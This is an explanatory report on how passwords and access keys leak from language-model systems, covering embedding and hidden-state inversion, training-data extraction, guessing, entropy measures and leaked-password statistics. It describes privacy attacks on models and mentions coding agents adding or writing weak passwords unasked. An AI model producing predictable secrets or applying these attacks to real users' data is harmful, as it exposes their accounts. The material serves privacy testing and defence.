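# Passwords and other short secrets in language models: how they are memorised, recovered and used to test privacy

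## Password-like strings and the places where a language model can leak them

A language model is a program trained on a large body of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies build these models into search tools, coding assistants and customer support, where users sometimes type in passwords, access keys or ID numbers. Such password-like strings are short and carry little ordinary meaning. A password with one wrong character is usually useless to whoever recovers it, whereas the gist of a medical note is enough to reveal the illness. Researchers who test for leaks therefore tend to measure the exact-match rate, which is the share of strings recovered with every character or token right. It is unsettled whether these strings leak more readily than ordinary text, partly because they can leak from several different places in a system.

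A customer who cannot log in to a web shop might open the support chat and write that the password mossyKettle83 no longer works, even though nobody asked for it. In August 2025, intruders copied customer-support records, some containing secrets like this, from a number of companies. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), told its customers to treat any logs, access keys or passwords in their support tickets as compromised. According to Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025), Cloudflare found 104 of its own access keys in the stolen data, although it does not ask customers to send such information.

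People also paste secrets into chatbots. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, searched some 83,000 public ChatGPT conversations that contained program code. They found 84 in which the user had supplied a real secret, containing 34 distinct keys in total. Their search started from labels that programmers put in front of keys, so it would probably have missed a login password in an ordinary sentence, and the count is weak evidence of how often people type those.

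The intruders in the Cloudflare case read plain text and didn't need a language model. A support system that contains a language model also holds the customer's message in other forms.

### From a message to tokens, vectors and weights

Before the model processes the message, a fixed program splits it into tokens, the units of text a language model reads. Each token comes from a list of tens of thousands and can be anything from a single character to a whole word. A common word such as "password" is usually one token. The string mossyKettle83 is not on any such list, so it might be split into "m", "ossy", "K", "ettle" and "83". *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) used a collection of leaked passwords whose compilers had graded them by strength. The easy passwords averaged 3.5 tokens and the hard ones 11.2.

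The model then looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token position by mixing in information from other positions. In models that generate text from left to right, the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*). The password's five tokens therefore produce five hidden states in each layer, and the one for "83" also contains some information about the earlier token "ettle".

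To find earlier tickets about the same problem, the shop's search tool computes a sentence embedding, a single vector that represents the whole message. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes two common ways to compute this vector, keeping only the last hidden state or averaging all of them. Developers train embedding models to give related texts vectors that point in nearly the same direction. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the directions are the same. Complaints about failed logins therefore get similar vectors even when they are worded differently. This training neither rewards the model for keeping the exact spelling of mossyKettle83 nor deliberately removes it.

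The shop may well store these embeddings with an outside firm. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) describe this arrangement in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The data owner sends embeddings instead of text to a hosted database, which answers a search with the index number of the matching document. Many operators assume this setup guarantees privacy. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) examine that assumption on current commercial embedding models.

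Hidden states can leave the machine as well. In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and a server runs the rest, so only hidden states cross the network. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, give three reasons for splitting the model: a phone cannot run a large model by itself, the user would rather not send raw text, and the developer would rather not hand over the whole model. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which compares ways to keep requests private, uses as its reference a system called Petals, in which a remote host receives the hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski mention retrieval systems that compute the hidden states of sensitive documents in advance and store them for reuse. The customer's password could therefore remain in the stored states after the message is deleted.

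All these vectors belong to one particular message, but every user of the model shares the same weights. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so the password can affect them only if a developer later trains on the chat.

Of the places the password could end up, the model's weights are the least certain. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumer chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. But a web shop would more likely buy a business product, which typically comes with stronger contractual and technical protection, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer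 AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Inversion, extraction and guessing

Suppose a stranger obtains the password mossyKettle83. People call this "recovery" whether the stranger worked it out from a vector, extracted it from a trained model or guessed it, but these events have little in common.

Inversion starts from vectors that a model computed from the message. With a sentence embedding, the attacker needs the vector and the ability to run the same embedding model on texts of the attacker's own choosing. For a commercial model any paying customer has that ability. Elaasar and Lopes assume no access to the model's weights, and they point out that the vector may come from a database, a cache or the traffic between two services. Morris and colleagues write the problem as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to the stolen one:

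$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Here *e* is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model and *x* ranges over possible texts. Nobody can try every text, so Morris and colleagues train a second model on pairs of texts and embeddings. This model proposes a text, compares the text's embedding with the stolen one and corrects the text, over several rounds. The attacker can tell when the search has succeeded because two different texts almost never share an embedding, so a cosine similarity of exactly 1 means the proposed text is almost certainly the original.

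Inverting hidden states, in the form studied by Słowikowski and Majewski and by Fan and Wang, takes more access, because the attacker needs the model's weights as well as the hidden states. In Fan and Wang's split-inference setting, the attacker is the server itself, which follows the agreed procedure, legitimately receives the hidden states and already holds the weights. It also has more information than someone who steals a sentence embedding, because it receives a separate vector for each token. Neither kind of inversion depends on the model having trained on the password, so a newly invented password is as exposed as an old one.

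Extraction, by contrast, means getting a model to reproduce text that it memorised in training, and requires no vector from the customer's message. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker prompts the model, samples its outputs and picks out those most likely to be training text, often the ones to which the model gives a high probability. Access to a public chatbot can be enough. But the password must have been in the training data, and training must have left a specific enough trace of it in the weights.

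In the strict sense, memorisation means that trace, the storage in the weights of a particular training string that could not be predicted from general patterns. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any verbatim repetition of training text. The loose sense can mislead when applied to passwords, since a model may produce a popular one merely because it fits the pattern of what people choose. Extraction also differs from what Song and Raghunathan call membership inference, where the attacker already has a text and wants to know only whether the model was trained on it.

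Guessing a password requires no model, only a way to check the answer. Someone who has never touched the shop's systems can try popular passwords at the login page. Guesses are easy to mistake for leaks. If a tester asks a model to complete a sentence about a password and the model writes a word followed by two digits, the result may well be somebody's real password, even though the model has disclosed nothing about that person. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that cues in the prompt, more than memorisation, explain much of the leakage of personal data reported in earlier work. A similar mistake is possible with machine-made keys, because models that write program code also generate fake ones, as *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) points out. An output in the right format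 therefore counts as an extraction only once someone has matched it to a real key.

Some leaks fall under none of these headings. A chatbot that repeats to one user a password from its own standing instructions has copied text from its current input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore argues that a privacy test must state where the data is, whether in the weights, the text the model is currently processing, a search index or the logs. The remedy also depends on the location. Strict access rules on the shop's search index don't protect a password that an employee has pasted into the chatbot's instructions.

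### Chosen passwords and random keys

The example so far has been one password that a person made up. Much of the research concerns strings whose characters are picked by a random number generator, such as the access keys that services issue. An invented example is shop_9TqXw2vLb7Rm4HsC. The words "short, structured and high-entropy" do not fit both kinds of string, and sometimes fit neither, though writers on the subject tend to use them for both.

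The password mossyKettle83 is short and follows a common pattern: two ordinary words, a capital where the second begins, and two digits at the end. Its source entropy, the average uncertainty in bits of the process that produced it, is therefore likely to be much lower than its thirteen characters suggest. An informed guesser is then likely to need fewer guesses to find it, and that number of guesses is called its guessability.

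Keys also have structure, but it helps a guesser very little. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* deals with six common types of commercial key, all of which follow fixed formats that a simple search pattern can describe. The format may reveal a key's length and which company issued it, but not the random part. If that part has sixteen characters, each chosen uniformly at random from the 62 letters and digits, there are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a guesser who tried a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all.

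A random secret is not necessarily safe, though. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, even if it comes from a perfect random number generator. ID numbers are often only partly random, because an issuer may build in a date of birth or a check digit.

A string's appearance also doesn't show where it came from. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, describes a newer kind of password, written by a language model when someone asks for a strong one or by a coding agent that adds one to a program unasked. These passwords look random, but a language model works by predicting likely tokens rather than drawing characters evenly, and Irregular calls them fundamentally insecure. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders, and it relied most on the digits in a string and on how varied its characters were. A model-written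 password would presumably look random by both measures.

How much a match proves also depends on the string's origin. If a model outputs the whole of shop_9TqXw2vLb7Rm4HsC, the tester can dismiss coincidence and ask whether the key came from the weights or from the prompt. The tester needs to rule out coincidence first when the output is a popular password.

### The claim that such strings are easier to recover

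Słowikowski and Majewski reconstructed text from the hidden states of GPT-2 small, an early language model that is very small by current standards. Most of their errors fell on very common words such as "the" and "of", while rarer tokens were recovered more reliably. They suggested that random passwords "may be easier to recover than natural language", but did not test any. Applied to password-like strings and language models in general, this suggestion could mean at least three things.

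It could mean that password-like strings are easier to invert, so that an attacker with the same vectors and the same access recovers more passwords exactly than pieces of ordinary text of the same length. The answer may differ between hidden states and sentence embeddings. Each token has its own hidden state, which may make unusual tokens easier to recover, whereas developers train sentence embeddings to capture meaning, and a password has very little.

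Or it could mean that such strings are easier to memorise, so that a model learns them after fewer repetitions than an ordinary sentence, or reproduces them with less prompting. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, extraction works best on training text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented. Password-like strings don't always meet these conditions together, since a random key is rare but may occur in a single file, while a popular password is duplicated many times and is not rare.

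The remaining possibility is that such strings are only easier to guess. This could be true of passwords that people choose, and of very short random ones such as PINs, even if no model leaks anything. A tester would have to rule out guessing for mossyKettle83 before accepting either of the other two explanations. The shop's sixteen-character key is practically impossible to guess, so whatever makes it easy or hard to recover must lie in the vectors or the weights.

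## Entropy and guessability: what makes a string hard to guess

To rule out that a model guessed a string like mossyKettle83, a tester has to know how many tries guessing it would take. This number depends on how the string was created and how long the guesser is willing to keep trying. Researchers express it in bits, using several measures that can give very different values for the same set of passwords.

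### Entropy belongs to the source

Information theory treats a secret as one draw from a source, which may be a random number generator or a population of people choosing passwords. The source gives each possible string *x* a probability *p(x)*, and its Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Source entropy is calculated over whole strings, so the sum includes every string the source could have produced. If there are *N* equally likely strings, the entropy is log₂ *N*, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If some strings are more likely than others, the entropy is lower.

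Source entropy depends on how a password is chosen, not on how it is spelled. Take the invented password marta84. If a program picked each of its seven characters evenly from the 26 lowercase letters and ten digits, there would be about 78 billion possible strings, or 36 bits of source entropy. If a person instead took one of 10,000 first names and added two digits, with every combination equally likely, there would be a million possibilities, or about 20 bits. Both processes can produce marta84, but a guesser who knows that the second was used needs at most a million tries. Even 20 bits is probably too high for real people, because some names are far more common than others and many people pick the digits of a birth year.

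A single password has a surprisal, −log₂ *p(x)*, where *p(x)* is the probability that its source produces it. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything the source might produce. People often speak of the entropy of a single password, which Bonneau calls mathematically incorrect in *The science of guessing*, a statistical study of the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. With only one password in hand, "you have to reason about what set it came from", as Bonneau put it in *Statistical Metrics for Individual Password Strength (Transcript of Discussion)* (2012). The paper under discussion, *Statistical Metrics for Individual Password Strength* (2012), therefore rates a password against a large sample of other passwords and ignores its spelling.

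A sample of passwords is a poor guide to how easily rare ones can be guessed. *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark for programs that learn to guess passwords, uses test collections in which nearly 90% of the passwords are unique. One program still guessed close to 40% of the rare passwords, and another close to 50%. Many rare passwords are probably slight variations on popular ones, so a password that only one person uses may still be easy to guess.

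### Two figures for one access key

The issuer of a machine-made key at least knows how it was generated. If a generator picks each of a key's 36 characters evenly and independently from the 62 letters and digits, the source entropy is 36 × log₂ 62, or about 214 bits. The code-hosting site GitHub issues personal access tokens of this design, yet Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, give 5.915 bits for such a token.

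The two figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues take the whole 40-character string, a fixed four-character prefix followed by 36 characters that they treat as random. They work out how often each character should appear in it and put those frequencies into the entropy formula. The result describes how evenly the key uses its alphabet of 63 symbols, for which the maximum is 5.977 bits. (They also count over tokens, which matters for memorisation but not for guessing.)

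A character count of this kind ignores order. The string abcdefgh has eight different characters, so it scores 3 bits per character, the maximum for an eight-character string, yet it would be among a guesser's first tries. Multiplying the figure by the length doesn't give the source entropy. For the GitHub key, 40 × 5.915 gives 237 bits, more than the 214 bits that 36 random characters can hold, because the calculation also counts the four-character prefix that every such key shares.

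Even 214 bits is too high for GitHub's real keys. According to GitHub, the last six characters are a checksum, which lets a scanning program reject a fake key without consulting a database. Only the other 30 characters are random, so the source entropy is 178 bits. This can't be determined by looking at a single key. The correction makes no practical difference here, because nobody can search that many possibilities in either case, but it matters for shorter strings. A nine-digit ID number that ends in a check digit has at most 100 million possible values, not a billion.

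### One average can hide the weak accounts

When all strings are equally likely, the various measures of guessing difficulty agree once they are in bits, so one figure is enough for a random key. People's passwords are not equally likely. Imagine a site where 1% of users share one password and the other 99% each draw evenly from 2⁴⁰ other strings, about a trillion. The shared password has a surprisal of 6.64 bits and each of the others 40.01 bits, so the Shannon entropy is

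$$H = 0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 40.01 \approx 39.7 \text{ bits}$$

That looks respectable. But an attacker who tries the shared password once on each of a thousand accounts will open about ten of them. Min-entropy captures this weakness, because it depends only on the probability of the likeliest string:

$$H_{\infty} = -\log_2 p_{\max} = -\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

The example is not far-fetched, as the most common password in Bonneau's Yahoo data belonged to 1.08% of users.

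Shannon entropy does not measure how hard a password is to guess. It gives, to within one bit, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a string when each question can be about any set of strings, for example whether the password begins with a letter before *n*. But someone guessing at a login page can test only one exact string at a time.

Guesswork seems closer to what an attacker does. It is the average number of guesses needed by someone who tries strings from the most to the least probable and never gives up:

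$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} i \cdot p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th most common string. For the imaginary site, guesswork is about 544 billion, which again hides the 1%. A few very strong passwords can also make guesswork misleadingly large. In the passwords leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009, more than twenty of some 32 million users appear to have used random 128-bit strings. By Bonneau's calculation, these alone raise the guesswork of the whole collection to at least 2¹⁰⁶, although any real attacker would skip those accounts.

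Bonneau therefore prefers measures of partial guessing, in which the attacker can stop early. One is the share of accounts, λ, that the attacker opens with a fixed number of guesses per account, β. Another is the number of guesses per account needed to open a fixed share. To compare the results, Bonneau converts each into the size, in bits, of an evenly random source that would resist the same attack equally well. For a fixed number of guesses, the conversion is log₂(β/λ). Ten guesses per account on the imaginary site open about 1% of accounts, which gives log₂(10/0.01), or about 10 bits.

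| Measure | Attacker it describes | Imaginary site |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | None that guesses whole passwords | 39.7 bits |
| Min-entropy | Tries the likeliest password once | 6.6 bits |
| Success within ten guesses | Stops after ten tries per account | 10.0 bits |
| Guesses needed for half the accounts | Stops once half the accounts are open | 40.0 bits |
| Guesswork | Never stops | 40.0 bits |

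Guessability depends on both the source of the secret and the attacker. Bonneau suggests the ten-guess figure for attacks through a login page, which may lock an account after a few failures, and the half-the-accounts figure for attackers who can test unlimited guesses offline. Min-entropy is the cautious choice, since none of the other measures can fall below it. It can also be estimated from much less data. Bonneau's estimates of Shannon entropy were still rising at 69 million users, but about 16,000 users were enough to estimate min-entropy to within a tenth of a bit.

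### Passwords written by language models

Passwords generated by language models contain some randomness, because a random number generator picks each token according to the probabilities that the model assigns. However, those probabilities can be very lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of cases. That is a min-entropy of less than 0.4 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a uniform draw. When the request excluded 42, the model gave 37 about half the time. Five other model families also produced certain numbers disproportionately often.

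Kaspersky (2025), a security company, generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and ran them through its own machine-learning strength test. 88% of DeepSeek's passwords failed, as did 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's. Between a quarter and a third of each model's passwords lacked digits or symbols, which explains part of the weakness but is a different fault from being predictable. The percentages are hard to interpret because Kaspersky gives no score for truly random strings and sells a password manager, which it recommends in the same announcement.

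The study by Irregular is more informative because it looked for repetition. Its researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. Password-strength meters had rated a password from the same model at about 100 bits, and one meter estimated that cracking it would take centuries. A meter examines only the string itself, checking for dictionary words and familiar formats. If it finds none, it assumes the characters were chosen at random, which was wrong in this case.

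Irregular then estimated the entropy at each character position from the 50 passwords and added up the results to get about 27 bits, against 98 for sixteen characters picked uniformly at random from the same 70 symbols. The estimate is rough because fifty passwords are too few to show all the characters that might appear at a position, which pushes it down, and adding up positions as if they were independent pushes it up. The repeated password is firmer evidence. It made up 36% of the sample, so its surprisal was about 1.5 bits, and an attacker who knew of it could expect to be right on the first try about a third of the time, which neither entropy figure shows.

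For GPT-5.2, Irregular could read some of the model's probabilities. It followed a single 20-character password and summed the entropy at each step, which gave about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for characters drawn uniformly at random. One character had a probability of 99.7%. A full measurement would average over many passwords, since each character changes the odds for the next. Irregular equates 20 bits with about a million guesses, which is accurate only if all the possible passwords are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, many would be guessed much sooner and some much later.

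A model's passwords can be predictable even when no two are the same. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed secrets, extended Irregular's test to 200 passwords from each of 40 models. The GPT-5 family produced no duplicates, but 6% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained the same six-character sequence, about 41 billion times the rate expected by chance.

Uneven use of characters is the most visible flaw in strings generated by language models, but repeated sequences are a more serious one. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models for random 16-character strings over the 95 printable characters and collected 16,000 characters from each. All six failed a test of uniformity. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the characters, but MiniMax-M2.5 used all 95 and failed as well. Sixteen independent,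 even draws from 29 characters would still have 78 bits of entropy, which is plenty for most purposes. Guo and colleagues saw repeated sequences in another model, Qwen3.5-27B, which began string after string with the same eight characters.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, does little to make a model's passwords harder to guess. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models asked for random numbers still chose the same numbers most often at every temperature. When Irregular set Claude Opus 4.6 to the highest temperature it accepts, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

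An outside random number generator solves the problem. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can produce reasonably random numbers either with such tools or by working through a random-number algorithm in text. The text method is unsuitable for secrets because the algorithm is deterministic, so its output has no more entropy than the starting number, which the model would have to choose itself. Coding agents can run a proper generator but don't always do so. Irregular found that Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, typically used a generator when asked to "generate" a password but wrote the password directly when asked to "suggest" one. The user would see no obvious difference between the results.

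Text from a language model can still be hard to guess. Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, use models to write passphrases and measure their security by the entropy of the output. They can offer a guarantee because they measure the source that generates the passphrases, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a password has no such measurement.

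Model-written passwords also seem to be uncommon so far. GitGuardian ran a classifier over 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 and attributed 28,000 to language models, fewer than one in a thousand. This count is an estimate, because the origin of most of the passwords is unknown. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread.

### What prior knowledge can add

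Knowing how a secret was chosen can reduce a guesser's uncertainty by at most the difference between the entropy of a uniform random draw and the entropy of the source. For marta84, knowing that the password is a name followed by two digits reduces the uncertainty by 16 bits, from 36 to 20. For a random key, a guesser who already knows the format gains nothing more from knowing the source.

The same limit applies to someone who already has imperfect evidence about a string, such as a noisy recording or a stolen vector. Bayes' rule says how to combine the evidence *e* with knowledge of the source:

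$$P(x \mid e) \propto P(e \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Suppose the evidence fits msrta84 three times as well as marta84. If a generator picked the characters uniformly at random, *P(x)* is the same for both strings, so msrta84 is three times as likely. If the source produces names followed by digits, msrta84 is almost impossible, so marta84 is far more likely.

In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to correct errors in text recovered from the sound of typing. The correction raised the exact-match rate by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-like passwords, whose entropy they estimated at 28 to 34 bits. For random strings, with an estimated 52 to 92 bits, the rate rose by at most 2 to 3 points.

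Bayes' rule predicts the direction of the result, but its size is less certain because Maurya and colleagues report neither the exact-match rates before correction nor the number of passwords in each group. The small gain on random strings may be noise. They also took some of the human-like passwords from common leaks, which may have been in a language model's training data, so part of the larger gain could come from recall of particular passwords rather than general knowledge of how people make them.

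An inversion program may recover chosen passwords exactly more often than random keys because it fills gaps with likely guesses, so a higher exact-match rate on passwords would not show that the vectors hold more information about them. Random keys are a cleaner test because any success beyond their fixed format must come from the vectors.

Prior knowledge must also fit the source. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) found that three small general-purpose language models with no special training on passwords were poor at guessing them. *PassGPT+* (2026) took a model that already knew ordinary language and trained it on passwords. The resulting model guessed significantly better than PassGPT, an earlier model trained only on passwords. Knowing ordinary language therefore seems to help a model guess passwords, but only after it has also learned how people turn words into them.

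## What leaked password collections show about human choices

Most of what researchers know about how people choose passwords comes from stolen ones. The early studies were small, and Bonneau traces them to a 1979 analysis of 3,000 passwords. Since then, websites have leaked millions of passwords at a time, and criminals have combined these leaks into files with billions of lines. The largest files are among the least useful for studying choices, because they mix duplicates, junk and passwords of unknown age.

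### From RockYou to the billion-line files

The gaming website RockYou lost its 32 million users' passwords in 2009, all stored as plain text. The collection has one entry per account, so researchers can count how many people chose the same password. The free web-hosting company 000webhost lost another set in 2015. *Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (2020), a study of guessing programs, cites a press report that put the number of passwords at 13 million.

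Other sites keep only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. If a site hashes every password in the same way, identical passwords have identical hashes, and a researcher can count them without knowing what they are. Bonneau could do this with some 550,000 passwords that leaked from the gaming website Battlefield Heroes in 2011. A full count was not possible for the nearly one million passwords that leaked from the blogging site Gawker in 2010, because Gawker had mixed a salt, a value that varies between accounts, into each password before hashing it.

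Later compilations borrowed the RockYou name. According to Security Boulevard's *Biggest Ever Password Leak* (2024), RockYou2021 had 8.4 billion entries and RockYou2024 added another 1.5 billion. Security Affairs reports that RockYou2024 probably draws on more than 4,000 databases. But Specops, which sells password-security software, examined the file and called it "mostly garbage data". Cyberint, another security company, found entries too short or too long to be anyone's password. Even a clean list of distinct passwords would not show how many people had chosen each one.

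Better figures exist for a collection that made headlines in June 2025 as a leak of 16 billion passwords. It consisted of stealer logs, which malicious software records on infected computers as people log in to websites. *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")* analyses about 17% of the collection. Its author, Hunt, runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have leaked.

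| What Hunt counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Rows in the files | 2.7 billion |
| Distinct combinations of website, email address and password | 325 million |
| Distinct passwords | 231 million |
| Distinct email addresses | 109 million |
| Distinct passwords new to Hunt's service | about 9 million |

So there were about 25 rows for every email address. Hunt expects that the full 16 billion rows would shrink even more, since further files would mostly repeat the same people.

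A second collection from 2025 had far more new material. The security firm Synthient gathered credential-stuffing lists, which criminals use to try people's known passwords at other websites. Hunt explains in *Inside the Synthient Threat Data* that criminals typically compile these lists from other sources instead of recording the passwords on infected machines. In *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*, he counted 1.3 billion distinct passwords, 625 million of them new to the service. Passwords new to the service may still be old. When Hunt asked a handful of subscribers about their entries, several recognised passwords they had last used about ten years earlier.

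The record counts in 2026 headlines are harder to interpret. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn "colossal" breach exposes 24 billion records including personal info*, describes a single database of earlier leaks that somebody had collected. In November a researcher found nearly two billion login records in another database, which had no password or encryption, according to TechSpot's *Researcher finds unprotected database with about 2 billion credentials* (2026). GeekRadar's *Nearly two billion credentials were exposed. How many people does that represent?* (2026) notes that the researcher examined a limited sample and estimated totals by counting lines that mentioned particular services. Such counts can overstate the number of people affected, since one person with two mailboxes could account for three lines.

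### Seventy million Yahoo users

Bonneau avoided these problems by collecting passwords with Yahoo's cooperation. For 48 hours in May 2011, a program in front of Yahoo's login servers combined each password with a long random value, the same one for everybody, and hashed the result. It counted each user once and kept only the number of times each hash occurred. The researchers destroyed the random value before the analysis, so nobody could test guesses against the hashes. The study has exact counts for 69,301,337 users but no record of how the passwords were spelled.

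The program kept separate counts for 328 groups of users, some of them too small to analyse. The table gives Bonneau's estimates for some of the larger groups and for two leaks. Each estimate is the length in bits of a random secret that would be equally hard to guess. The last column assumes that the attacker stops guessing on an account once its password is found.

| Group | Ten guesses per account | Half the accounts |
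|---|---|---|
| All Yahoo users | 9.1 bits | 21.6 bits |
| RockYou leak | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Battlefield Heroes leak | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| Yahoo users aged 13–24 | 8.7 | 20.9 |
| Aged 55 and over | 9.8 | 21.4 |
| Indonesian speakers | 7.9 | 17.0 |
| Korean speakers | 9.5 | 22.7 |
| Registered with no minimum length | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| Registered with a six-character minimum | 9.0 | 21.6 |
| Users of Yahoo's shopping service | 10.5 | 21.4 |
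| Changed their password five or more times | 10.9 | 25.9 |

At 9.1 bits, an attacker who makes ten well-chosen guesses per account can open slightly under 2% of accounts. Opening half of them takes about two million guesses per account, which is impractical at a login page but quick with a stolen file of hashes. Bonneau's rule of thumb is 10 bits against online guessing and 20 against offline guessing. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The science of password guessing* (2012), a plain summary of the study, gives ranges of 5 to 10 bits and 15 to 25 bits, respectively.

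The groups differ less than expected. Ten guesses open about 4% of the accounts of Indonesian speakers and 0.5% of the accounts of people who had changed their password at least five times, so no group is safe. People who had stored a payment card with the shopping service avoided the most popular passwords more often, but their accounts were no harder to open in an offline attack. This is evidence against the theory that people choose weak passwords only where little is at stake.

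Site rules also had a small effect. The registration form with a six-character minimum also displayed a strength indicator, and its users' passwords gained about one bit of resistance to offline guessing and none to online guessing. Yahoo did not assign people to the forms at random, though, so other differences between the two groups may have hidden or exaggerated the effect. Bonneau also warns that a stricter policy might produce passwords much harder to guess.

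### A few favourites and a long tail

In the Yahoo data, the most common password belonged to about one user in a hundred, while 42.5% of users had one that nobody else in the sample had chosen. Word counts in ordinary text have a similar shape. They roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency *f* of the item at rank *r* is

$$f(r) \propto r^{-s}$$

with *s* close to 1. If *s* is exactly 1, the second most common item occurs half as often as the first and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices* (2011), which describes itself as the first test of the law on passwords, fitted it to lists from four websites.

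Bonneau doubts that the law holds exactly. In an equivalent form of the law, the best-fitting exponent was 4.21 for a sample of 100,000 Yahoo users and fell steadily as the sample grew, to 2.99 for all 69 million. A true exponent would not depend on sample size. Bonneau instead used a more flexible formula from research on word frequencies. It gave steadier estimates but also failed a strict test of fit.

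The choice of formula matters most for rare passwords. In *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, Blocki and Liu (2021) derived limits on an ideal attacker's success that hold for any password distribution. They applied these limits to eight collections, including RockYou, 000webhost and the Yahoo counts, which Bonneau (2015) altered slightly to protect privacy and released as the *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus*. In some cases, a fitted Zipf curve overestimated the attacker's success by at least 12%.

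Raw counts have a similar flaw. Someone who tries every password in a leak will open every account in that leak, but this success rate is a poor guide to accounts outside it. Blocki and Liu therefore split a collection at random, took the most common passwords from one part and counted how many accounts those passwords opened in the other. This gives a minimum for the share of accounts an ideal attacker could open. Using a second method, they put that minimum for RockYou at 72.7% after 130 million guesses per account.

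They also found that real guessing programs do much worse than an ideal attacker who knows how often a site's users chose each password. With about 8.4 million guesses per account, the best program they tested opened at most 14% of the 000webhost accounts, whereas the ideal attacker would open at least 39%. A password that today's programs fail to find may therefore still be quite guessable.

*Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing* (Murray and Malone, 2018) showed that a leaked sample of one site's passwords helps to guess the rest better than a sample from elsewhere. Yet people all over the world share some favourite passwords. Bonneau tried the thousand most popular passwords of one language group on the accounts of another. On French speakers' accounts, their own group's list opened 10%, a list drawn from all Yahoo users opened 5%, and the Vietnamese speakers'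 list opened 2.1%. The most popular password accounted for at least 0.14% of users in every group. Bonneau suspected that such universal choices consist of digits, which need no translation.

### Names, words and small changes

The plain-text leaks support that suspicion. Six of RockYou's ten most popular passwords contained only digits, and the most popular was a simple run of them. The average RockYou password had 7.9 characters, 54% of the passwords included a digit, and only 3.7% included a symbol. *Enhancing Password Security Through a High-Accuracy Scoring Framework Using Random Forests* (2025) cites an analysis of more than a billion leaked passwords in which 70% contained digits and 26% contained only lowercase letters. The two sets of passwords come from different mixtures of websites, so the difference between 54% and 70% doesn't show that people have come to favour digits more.

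Guessing experiments can distinguish names from random strings, which character counts cannot do. Two studies from around 1990, reviewed by Bonneau, guessed between 22% and 24% of passwords using lists of names, sports teams, films and similar words. Later programs added rules that capitalise a word, reverse it or replace letters with digits. *When Intelligence Fails* lists appended years and special characters among the common habits, and one of the guessing methods it tests relies on keyboard patterns, which are runs of neighbouring keys. A program that adds two digits to first names would guess the invented password marta84. However, most studies in Bonneau's review put the share of passwords with no obvious meaning at 10% to 40%, though some of those may be meaningful to their owners.

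People who have to change a password often make a small alteration to the old one. One of Hunt's subscribers recognised two leaked passwords, an old one and a newer one, still in use, that only added two exclamation marks to the end. Another had used a leaked password on several accounts that were still active. These replies are too few to show how common reuse is. Reuse also distorts the collections, because a person who logs in to a hundred websites with the same password can appear a hundred times in a stealer log and make that password look popular.

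Hunt notes that every possible four-digit PIN has appeared in leaked data. This is unsurprising, since there are only 10,000 of them, and finding a particular PIN in a leak reveals nothing about whose it was.

### What the collections leave out

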